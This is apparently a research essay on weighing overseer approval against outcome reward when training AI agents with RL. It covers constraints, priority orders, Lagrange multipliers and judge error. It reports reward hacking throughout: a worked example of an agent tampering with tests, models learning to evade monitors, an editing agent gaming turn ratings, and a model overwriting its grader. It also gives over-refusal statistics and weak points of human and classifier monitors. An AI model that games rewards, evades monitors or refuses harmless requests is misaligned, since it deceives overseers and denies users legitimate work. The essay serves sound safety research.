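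In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before adopting MONA, because agents were still too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify giving up strategies whose value overseers can't recognise. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. That exception may now apply more widely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) list recent real-world incidents that may stem from reward hacking and find that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors during training.

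## Is a threshold or a priority order easier to set than a weight?

A weighted sum requires the designer to choose one number. Most of the alternatives require more choices, but the extra settings don't all matter in the same way.

| Rule | Settings that decide which policy is best | Extra settings that affect only how training gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight | None |
| Constraint on approval | Threshold, and whether it covers averages, episodes or steps | The multiplier's starting value, step size and damping |
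| Strict priority | Order of the signals, slack | A multiplier, in the policy-gradient versions |
| Gated reward | Which signal is the gate, pass level, any bonus or partial credit | None |
| MONA | Scale of approval relative to immediate reward, size of a step | None |

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, while a poor multiplier step size only makes the intended problem harder to solve well. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because training may end while a slow multiplier is still far from its final value. Still, the distinction means the rule with the fewest settings isn't necessarily the easiest to use.

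### Changing the units or the overseer

A good setting should still work after changes that have nothing to do with what the designer wants. For example, a team might report the percentage of tests passed instead of the number out of ten, which multiplies outcome reward by ten. It might also score approval out of 100 instead of 1, or bring in a stricter overseer.

The table shows how these changes affect the bug-fixing agent if no setting is adjusted and the agent must commit to one option. The options are still P (1.00, 2), Q (0.95, 5), R (0.80, 6) and the tampering option S (0.40, 10), where the first number is approval and the second is tests passed.

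| Rule | Original choice | Outcome × 10 | Approval out of 100 | Every rating 0.10 lower | Deductions × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 20 | Q | S | P | Q | P |
| Threshold of 0.80 | R | R | S | Q | Q |
| Gate at 0.80 | R | R | S | Q | Q |
| Slack of 0.20 | R | R | P | R | Q |
| Strict order | P | P | P | P | P |

Multiplying outcome reward by ten makes the weighted sum switch from an honest repair to tampering. At a weight of 20, Q's total was 24 and S's was 18. After the change, the totals are 69 and 108, and the designer would have to raise the weight to 200 to restore the old ranking. The other rules in the table don't trade units of outcome against units of approval, so their choices stay the same. MONA has the same weakness as the weighted sum on any step that earns an immediate outcome reward.

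Scoring approval out of 100 disrupts every method except the strict order. A threshold or gate left at 0.80 now accepts all four options, including S, which scores 40, so the agent tampers. A slack left at 0.20 is now so narrow that only P counts as tied, and a weight of 20 also selects P. Rescaling each setting by a factor of 100 easily fixes these errors if someone notices them.

A stricter overseer is harder to correct for because there may be no simple conversion factor. If every rating falls by 0.10, the weighted sum and the slack still lead to the same choice, since all the options lose the same amount, but the threshold and the gate now reject R. In this test, a weight is more robust than a threshold. If the overseer instead deducts four times as much for each fault, Q's approval falls to 0.80, R's to 0.20 and S's to zero, and every rule that depends on a number changes its choice.

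The strict order selects P throughout, partly because it uses the tests only to break ties in approval. Its choice can still change with the rating scale when approval is an average over steps. Suppose one repair has ten steps rated 0.80, and another has five rated 1.00 and five rated 0.58, for an average of 0.79. If the overseer's new ratings are the squares of the old ones, the individual steps keep their ranking, but the averages become 0.64 and 0.67, so the second repair now ranks above the first.

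### The multiplier has units too

The scale of outcome reward doesn't affect a constraint's solution, but it does affect how many updates training takes to reach it. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.80 on average approval and a multiplier step size of 5, the agent stopped tampering after five updates. If outcome reward is ten times larger, the multiplier has to exceed 90.9 instead of 9.09, and the agent tampers for 46 updates. A fixed training budget could run out before the agent stops.

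Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that if rewards are multiplied by some factor, the multiplier's starting value, step size and damping must be multiplied by the same factor to give the same training run. They tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards, and training went very differently when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

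Their remedy is to rescale the cost gradient at each update to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy. With this change, training was nearly identical at all three scales.

The multiplier's learning rate matters even when the units stay fixed. A sensitivity study in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to it. *SHAPO* (2026) lists the multiplier's starting value among the settings that affect the trade-off between safety and performance.

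Damping makes the step size less critical. On one of their harder tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that a damped multiplier removed most oscillations at step sizes above 0.0001 and kept returns fairly high below 0.1. The usable step sizes therefore span a factor of about 1,000, but the damping strength must also be set.

### Making a weighted sum indifferent to units

A weighted sum can use the same idea. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO normalises only the sum, it favours whichever reward varies most. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. Multiplying the outcome reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the normalisation cancels the factor.

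This works by discarding the size of the differences. Suppose a GRPO group contains only Q and S. After separate normalisation, each Q response's approval advantage equals its outcome disadvantage in size, whatever the original numbers were, so any weight above 1 favours Q and any weight below 1 favours S. In a group containing only P and Q, any weight above 1 likewise favours P. A weight of 1.1 therefore correctly favours Q over S, which tampers, but it also favours P over Q, even though P passes three fewer tests and its approval is only 0.05 higher.

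In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) let the designer set how far each objective may move the policy in one update, measured by KL divergence. A larger allowance gives an objective more influence, and an allowance of zero gives it none. Changing an objective's units has no effect, so the designer of a cleaning robot, the paper's motivating example, doesn't have to weigh square feet cleaned against kilowatt-hours of energy and newtons of force. But an allowance doesn't specify an acceptable level of approval, so a designer who needs a particular level would still have to train, measure and adjust.

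### Searching for a weight

Ramirez and colleagues measured how long such a search can take by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits using at most half of its connections. They added a fixed penalty on the share of connections in use. A penalty of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a penalty of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs, each using the logarithmic midpoint between a penalty that was too weak and one that was too strong, brought the share to 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed a single run.

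Counting all seven runs slightly overstates the problem, because the run with a penalty of 1 had already met the limit. The rest of the search made the result more precise but didn't noticeably improve training accuracy, which was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs.

The other test by Ramirez and colleagues has a clearer trade-off. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with accuracy because only half the points belong to that class. The researchers tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed penalties and as multiplier step sizes.

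No fixed penalty hit the target of 70%. A penalty of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. But 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of about 84%. The five that failed were zero and the four smallest positive values, which moved the multiplier too slowly.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might find a penalty between 1 and 2.15 that works, and the successful multipliers all settled near 1.83. This suggests that a wide range of step sizes works but only a narrow range of penalties does. The test also used all 400 points at every update, so the multiplier was never updated from the noisy estimates that an agent's training produces.

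A search over weights can also find no weight that works. No coefficient solves the cosine and sine problem, and in Li and colleagues' sweep on their smaller model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to the hack.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that thresholds make it easier to hold developers accountable. A developer who lowers a penalty can describe the change as routine tuning, even if it lets a model break a rule more often. Lowering a threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 visibly relaxes the requirement, and anyone can check whether the finished model meets it. The argument seems to hold for approval too, although an approval threshold is only as informative as the overseer's ratings.

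### Writing requirements as rates

The search for weights gets harder when there are several requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this with video game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale.

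| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well at the main task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the main task |

A grid this coarse can miss good weights between its points, and an experienced engineer would search more cleverly. But the experiment shows how quickly trial and error becomes impractical when each attempt is a full training run.

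Roy and colleagues instead define each requirement as an event that either happens or doesn't at a given step. The average is then a rate, so the designer can directly set a threshold such as "off the lava 99% of the time". For a coding agent, "the overseer accepts at least 95% of steps" is easier to interpret than "average approval of at least 0.80". Rescaling is also no longer a problem, because a rate always lies between 0 and 1, though a stricter overseer would still accept fewer steps.

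The constrained agent could meet each requirement separately. When given all five at once, it met them but failed at the main task, because it had settled into harmless behaviour that it could not leave without temporarily breaking a rule. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and by using that constraint's multiplier to strengthen the main reward as well. The requirements were easy to write down, but training the agent to meet them and still do its task took further engineering.

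They also tested an impossible requirement, that the agent never touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until training collapsed. Training stayed stable when they normalised the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to add up to 1. The agent could then still learn when they later replaced the impossible requirement with a feasible one.

### Rates and weights on a driving task

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path from images. They set a 99% threshold for each of three requirements: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The remaining reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals.

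They compared this with equal weights and with weights based on the starting model's behaviour. The second set put 80% of the total weight on staying within the drivable area. The table gives results on difficult recorded scenes. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 1, and any serious violation in a scene sets that scene's score to 0.

| Training | Benchmark score | Stayed on drivable area | Progress |
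|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal weights | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Informed weights | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Benchmark score itself as reward (a gate) | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Thresholds of 99% | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

The weighted and constrained results are from the versions that normalised each signal separately. The thresholds clearly did better than either set of weights, although two sets are a small sample. The gate had no weight or threshold to tune, but one violation cancelled the whole reward. Girgis and colleagues attribute its poor result to the sparse signal.

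The constrained model also missed its 99% targets on these scenes. It avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time and drove in the right direction 98.9% of the time. A threshold makes such a shortfall easy to see, but setting one in training doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it when driving.

Girgis and colleagues found that under ordinary GRPO, a constraint's multiplier can stop reflecting how much the constraint counts. If GRPO normalises the combined reward, a constraint's effective weight is its multiplier times the standard deviation of its score, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the effective weight of every other term. In one run, the drivable-area constraint's multiplier was close to its maximum, but the constraint still fell short of its target while progress kept improving. Normalising each signal first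 made the agent respond to the multiplier much faster.

### A weight that fades to zero

Another way to avoid choosing one weight for all of training is to change the weight on a schedule. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with a 9-billion-parameter model that edits film trailers. One model judged the finished edit, and another rated each turn from the history so far and the immediate output of the agent's tools. These turn ratings are close to approval, because the model that gives them doesn't see the final result.

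The researchers trained three versions for 50 updates and tested each on 81 tasks from films outside the training set, with four attempts per task.

| Weight on turn ratings | Average outcome score | Attempts cut off for exceeding a budget | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| 0.5, then falling to 0 between updates 20 and 30 | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

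With the fixed weight, the turn ratings kept rising while outcome scores fell. The agent had learned to earn good ratings by inspecting footage and calling tools, often without delivering an edit. Zhao and colleagues normalised the two signals separately, so mismatched units don't explain the failure, and normalising the signals doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting one of them.

The fading weight kept some of the benefit of early guidance. Most of its advantage over outcome reward alone came from the longest type of task, where the average score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. But Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so finding the schedule took an extra run, and the same schedule might not suit another task.

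Fading is also the opposite of giving approval priority. For the last 20 updates, the agent trained on outcome reward alone, so nothing would have discouraged it from tampering with a flawed outcome measure. The schedule suits a case where approval is easier to exploit than the outcome measure. A threshold might have helped here too, since the agent would have earned nothing extra for ratings above it, but the experiment didn't include one.

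### When improving one signal worsens another

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining rewards avoid such problems. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They compared nine established methods, including a weighted sum and a Lagrangian, with one of their own. They said a run had interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved.

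Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 had interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was a weighted-sum run on the newer Qwen3 model. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method, and a setting's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

One of the Qwen2.5 models reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when trained on the weighted sum of all three objectives, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives rather than from unstable training. The Lagrangian did better than the weighted sum on this model, ending at about 0.44, but its accuracy also fell by at least 0.10 from its peak.

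Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a covariance law. In a small update, the average of each signal changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the combined score. For the sum O + wA, approval therefore changes in proportion to

Cov(A, O) + w·Var(A)

and outcome reward in proportion to

Var(O) + w·Cov(A, O)

Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts by choosing each of its four options equally often. The variance of approval is then about 0.055, the variance of outcome reward is 8.19, and their covariance is −0.64. Approval rises only if w is above 11.5 and outcome reward rises only if w is below 12.8, so both improve between those weights. Once the agent uses only Q and S, approval rises only if w is above 9.09 and outcome reward only if w is below 9.09, so no weight improves both. The range of weights that improve both depends on how often the agent currently chooses each option,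 and can disappear during training.

The law covers only one update at a time. It didn't predict the later fall in accuracy in the mathematics experiments, where negative covariances were rare.

Lu and Jiang's method raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target, so the designer has to guess the target instead of the weight. With the accuracy objective's target set at 0.40, the Qwen2.5 model ended with an accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum. With a target of 0.15, it ended at 0.351, no better than the weighted sum. On a larger model, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped.

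### Where the threshold comes from

The same objection applies to thresholds on approval. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that it is often hard to know a suitable limit in advance, such as how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what range of constraint values was realistic. Moskovitz and colleagues' first method for finding thresholds also took several full training runs.

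In the bug-fixing example, a threshold on every episode selects S up to 0.40, R up to 0.80, Q up to 0.95 and P above that. A designer who doesn't know what rating an acceptable repair gets could search for a threshold by bisection. Starting with the range from 0 to 1, it takes five runs to narrow it to a width of less than 0.05, about as many as a search for a weight.

A fixed weight can also perform well when it is tuned for each environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one chosen separately for each environment on training tasks. Across five simulated environments, the fixed version's returns were within 9% of the adaptive version's and higher in two. However, the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 10, and in one environment no value met the researchers' selection rule.

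A threshold has one practical advantage over a weight. Before training anything, a designer can collect a few hundred repairs of known quality, ask the overseer to rate them and see where the good ones fall. A weight can't be set this way, because the right value depends on which combinations of approval and outcome the trained agent can reach. The ratings are only a starting point, because their meaning can drift during training, as Dai, Chen and colleagues found.

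The same collection of repairs is useful whenever the overseer changes. If the old overseer scored acceptable repairs at 0.80 or higher and the new one scores them at 0.65 or higher, the designer can lower the threshold to 0.65 without another training run. This matters because thresholds and priority orders spare the designer from deciding how much outcome reward a unit of approval is worth, but make the result depend more heavily on the approval scale. A team that often changes its tests and rarely changes its overseer should find a threshold easier to maintain than a weight, though the advantage is much smaller if the team keeps replacing its overseer.

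## What putting approval first costs

### The multiplier as a price

Once constrained training settles, the Lagrange multiplier also measures how much outcome reward the designer gives up for each extra unit of approval required. Chittepu and colleagues call theirs a "shadow price for harmfulness", using the economist's term for the loss from tightening a limit slightly.

If the bug-fixing agent can randomise between options, the number of tests it gives up for more approval depends on the threshold. As before, P has an approval of 1.00 and passes two tests, Q has 0.95 and passes five, and S, which tampers with the tests, has 0.40 and passes ten. With a threshold of 0.40 or less, the agent can tamper every time, so it gives up no tests and the multiplier is zero. Between 0.40 and 0.95, the best policy mixes S with Q. The average number of tests passed falls from ten to five over this range,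 so the multiplier is 5/0.55, or about 9.09 tests per unit of approval. Above 0.95, the agent has to mix Q with P and loses three more tests over the last 0.05, which raises the multiplier to 60. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore loses about 0.09 tests between 0.40 and 0.95, and 0.60 tests above 0.95.

Strict priority raises approval to its maximum, no matter how much outcome reward is lost for each further unit of approval. That rate of loss may not be finite. Suppose the best outcome reward available at approval level A is 10√(1 − A). The outcome reward lost per unit of approval gained is then 5/√(1 − A), which is 50 at an approval of 0.99, 500 at 0.9999, and grows without limit as approval approaches 1. Chittepu and colleagues restrict their search for the multiplier to a bounded range partly because the best value need not be finite.

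The multiplier does not reliably measure the trade-off between the two objectives while it is still changing. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), which sets a minimum on task reward and minimises a cost, points out that the multiplier at first grows simply because the agent has not yet learned the task, and that it equals the trade-off only at convergence. In the earlier four-option training run, the multiplier never converged and kept moving between 8.5 and 11.

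### Small errors over many steps

The analysis above assumes that the overseer rates every step correctly. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently of one another, and an episode counts only if all 50 of its steps pass. A flawless episode then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of passing. For 90% of flawless episodes to pass, the overseer could wrongly reject only about one good step in 475.

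These errors also push the agent towards short episodes. A ten-step repair that passes five of the ten tests gets through the gate 82% of the time, so it earns 4.09 on average. A flawless 50-step repair that passes all ten earns 3.64 on average. The agent would learn the worse repair because it gives the overseer fewer chances to make a mistake.

Several changes reduce the damage, but each lets more bad work through. The table compares flawless episodes with episodes that contain one bad step, assuming a judge that also misses 10% of bad steps.

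| Rule for a 50-step episode | Flawless episodes accepted | Episodes with one bad step accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step must pass | 36% | 4% | 33 points |
| One rejection allowed | 74% | 41% | 33 points |
| Two rejections allowed | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| Every step must pass, with appeals to an independent second judge | 98% | 19% | 79 points |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes a theoretical result in which random errors slow learning in proportion to the difference in the last column. Allowing two rejections halves the signal that distinguishes honest agents from dishonest ones, even though it seems generous to the honest ones.

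A constraint on the average share of steps accepted avoids the compounding, because no single episode has to pass. An honest agent has 98% of its steps accepted and meets a threshold of 90%. But an agent that takes one bad step in every episode still has about 96% accepted, so it also meets the threshold and the constraint doesn't discourage the bad steps.

Appeals do best in the table because a good step fails only if both judges reject it, which happens 0.04% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the general rule. With n independent checks, accepting work that passes any of them reduces the wrongful rejection rate to its n-th power, while accepting only work that passes all of them does the same for the wrongful acceptance rate. No single rule does both. Independent judges are also hard to find.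 Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models were worth about two independent votes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's wrongful rejections, only 61% of flawless episodes survive.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a working system of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and a classifier decides whether to block its riskier actions. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from real use. A slower second stage, which reviews only the actions the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. If errors were independent and every block ended the session, 1% of harmless 50-action sessions would finish with the first stage alone, compared with 82% with both. The second stage also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, although that test set contained only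 52 actions.

In Claude Code, however, an agent whose action is blocked is told why and can try something else. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A wrongful block usually leads to only one retry. Training could similarly let the agent replace a rejected step instead of cancelling the whole episode's reward, although the agent could then keep trying until a bad step was approved.

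Real error rates are less uniform than a fixed 2% per step. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that checked answers without a reference solution rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. An approval requirement with errors like these would reject the most correct work on difficult tasks.

### Thresholds that no policy can meet

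An overseer that is consistently too harsh can make a reasonable threshold impossible to meet. If its ratings are 0.16 too low, an approval threshold of 0.90 requires a true approval of 1.06. If its ratings are 0.16 too high, the same threshold requires a true approval of only 0.74.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, ran into the first problem when training a model that answers questions about images and text. The constraints limited harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests to 10% each. The model that scored the answers overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so no policy could have satisfied the refusal limit. The multiplier on that limit climbed to 2.8 by the end of an 80-step run, although a separate judge put the true rate of wrongful refusals at 2%. Training therefore put growing pressure on the model to reduce refusals that were already under the limit, and the limit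 on harm had little effect.

A growing multiplier may mean that the constraint is unsatisfiable, as Ramirez and colleagues suggest, but it may also mean that the requirement is reasonable and the overseer's ratings are wrong. It is worth checking a sample of those ratings before relaxing the threshold.

If the approval threshold is impossible to meet and nobody intervenes, the multiplier eventually outweighs the outcome reward. With a threshold of 1.05, the multiplier rises past both values at which the bug-fixing agent's choice changes, and the agent ends up with P, as it would under strict priority. Capping the multiplier at 50 would keep the agent at Q, but the cap would then be an ordinary weight and the threshold would not affect the result. In a neural network, training can collapse, as it did when Roy and colleagues set an impossible requirement.

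Requiring zero failures causes a similar problem even when some policy can meet the requirement. The share of failed episodes can't be negative, so each stray rejection raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with this on a simulated driving task by tolerating a small violation. The multiplier can then fall whenever the estimated violation is below the tolerance, so training can recover if the multiplier rises too far early on.

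It can also be hard to tell whether a threshold is impossible to meet or training has failed to reach it. On another simulated driving task, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a Lagrangian method with three cost limits, and the cost exceeded all of them. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the average cost over the last ten rounds of training only from 43.8 to 42.5. Some settings had only one run, and other details differed, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general.

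*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes a more principled way to relax a threshold. The designer specifies a penalty for relaxing it, and training relaxes it until the marginal penalty would match or exceed the marginal gain. Suppose the bug-fixing designer starts with a threshold of 1.00 and sets the penalty for lowering it by z at 200z². The marginal penalty is 400z, which reaches 20 at z = 0.05. Each unit of relaxation gains 60 up to that point and only 9.09 beyond it, so the threshold settles at 0.95 and the agent chooses Q. The designer still has to decide how much approval is worth, but a rough estimate is enough here, because any coefficient between about 91 and 600 in place of 200 gives the same answer.

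### Computing time and extra judgements

The multiplier itself adds almost no overhead. Ramirez and colleagues measured overheads about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, and far smaller than the overhead of searching for a weight.

Those tests did not involve an overseer, which uses most of the resources when training an agent. With GRPO, a group of eight 50-step attempts needs eight outcome scores but 400 step ratings. A weighted sum needs the same 400 ratings, though, so the extra ratings come from using approval at all, whatever its priority.

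A threshold requires extra labelling, because the level of the ratings has to be right as well as their order. Han corrected the level by having a stronger judge label responses and fitting a curve from the scorer's ratings to the judge's. About 200 labels per question reduced the error to about 0.01. The scorer's error on harmfulness changed as the model learned, so the responses had to come from throughout a training run, which required an extra run without constraints.

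Adding a second checker also lengthens training. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics checkers that reject correct answers because of their format or notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the answers rejected in that study were correct. Sending rejected answers to a small second model raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. In another study they survey, a second checker added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

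Asking people for more judgements can make each one worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a designer who asks one person to rate every step of a long task should expect the later ratings to be less reliable.

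### Lost performance and refused requests

Most measurements of what a language model loses when trained for approval come from safety training, where the overseer judges whether an answer is safe. The model may get worse at unrelated tasks, which researchers call a safety tax, or it may refuse harmless requests, which they call over-refusal.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the first by training reasoning models with a reward for safety alone. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

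| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| Safety reward only, PPO | 44.1 | 62.1 | 72.2 |
| Safety reward only, GRPO | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

Average scores fell by about one to four points in the safety-only runs. The reward in these runs included nothing to protect performance on other tasks, so they are close to strict priority when approval never ties. The averages are somewhat noisy because one benchmark has only 30 problems, but the 7-billion-parameter model also lost 5 to 8 points on LiveCodeBench, a larger set of programming problems.

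SAVeR² adds ordinary reasoning problems to the training data. When a safety update would make the model worse at them, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. Lexicographic training uses the same projection idea, but here the priorities are reversed, so reasoning is protected from safety updates. On the 7-billion-parameter model, dropping the projection lowered scores by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, and did not improve safety. Sun and colleagues' claim that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax is nearly true on average, but this model's LiveCodeBench score still fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

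Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Before training, the same model refused 4.7% of harmless requests. After training with SAVeR² but without examples of harmless requests, it refused 47.7%. An overseer who sees only dangerous requests can't reward the model for telling them apart from harmless ones. Adding harmless examples cut the refusal rate to 22.3% but lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1.

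Each further gain in safety also seems to bring more wrongful refusals as models get safer. *TRACE* (2026) trains a chat model to resist attacks spread over several turns, and varies a setting called the penalty radius. At four increasing values, the model refused 12%, 17%, 23% and 48% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% before training. Over the same range, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell only from 31% to 24%. In Meta's experiments, Xu and colleagues used the same judges with three training methods. The resulting models gave unsafe answers to 5%, 2% and 1% of adversarial prompts, and their wrongful refusal rates were 4%, 12% and 24%. Wrongful refusals therefore rose by eight points as unsafe answers fell from 5% to 2%, and by another twelve as they fell from 2% to 1%, although the methods differed in more than their strictness.

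Losses this large are not inevitable. With the corrected scorer, Han's constrained model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of 1,037 adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO. Wrongful refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a set of 100 harmless queries, and general ability, tested on 300 questions, did not change. The model was small and the training short, but the result suggests that a limit on refusals and a well-calibrated overseer can keep the losses small.

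How developers teach safety also affects how well a model reasons. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that learn safety by imitating safe answers, usually written by people or other models. Rewriting those answers to resemble the model's own style preserved safety and raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with using them unchanged. In those cases, much of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from safety itself came from imitating answers in a different style.

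### Lost ability or removed hacks

A fall in outcome reward does not have to mean a fall in ability, because some of the lost reward may have come from cheating. To separate the two, a developer needs a held-out score that measures the real goal, that training never uses and that the agent cannot influence. If both scores use the same scale, then

reward lost by removing hacks = fall in outcome reward − fall in held-out score

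Suppose hidden tests show that the bug-fixing agent's tampered repairs pass one test out of ten, while the honest repairs pass as many as they appear to. Moving from S to Q lowers outcome reward by five but raises the held-out score by four. The formula attributes nine points to removing hacks, which is the number of tests that S appeared to pass but didn't. The rate of 9.09 points of outcome reward lost per unit of approval gained therefore doesn't reflect a real loss in performance. Moving from Q to P lowers both scores by three, so the rate of 60 for that move does reflect a real loss.

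The same comparison separates real losses from intended ones in earlier results. MONA scored lower on the loan task because it ignored nationality, as the researchers intended. In mathematics, gating lowered the score by 3 to 5 points, which was a real loss because the score counted correct answers to new problems.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared two ways of training a small coding model on short Python problems. One used the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and the other used a much larger set of extra tests. The researchers ran each version five times and fixed the analysis in advance. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems. A developer who looked only at reward might have concluded that the stricter tests made the model eight points worse, when they barely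 changed its ability.

Reducing hacking can also raise real performance. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite the program grading its code. It did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of problems honestly. When they reduced the credit for attempts in which the model's internal activity resembled taking a shortcut, overwriting fell to 24.9% and honest solutions rose to 12.0%.

For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score beside the training reward. The trusted score needs checking too. In one study they cite, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant as the gold standard. Hidden tests can miss the same errors as the visible ones, and a set of dangerous prompts cannot show how many harmless prompts the model now refuses.
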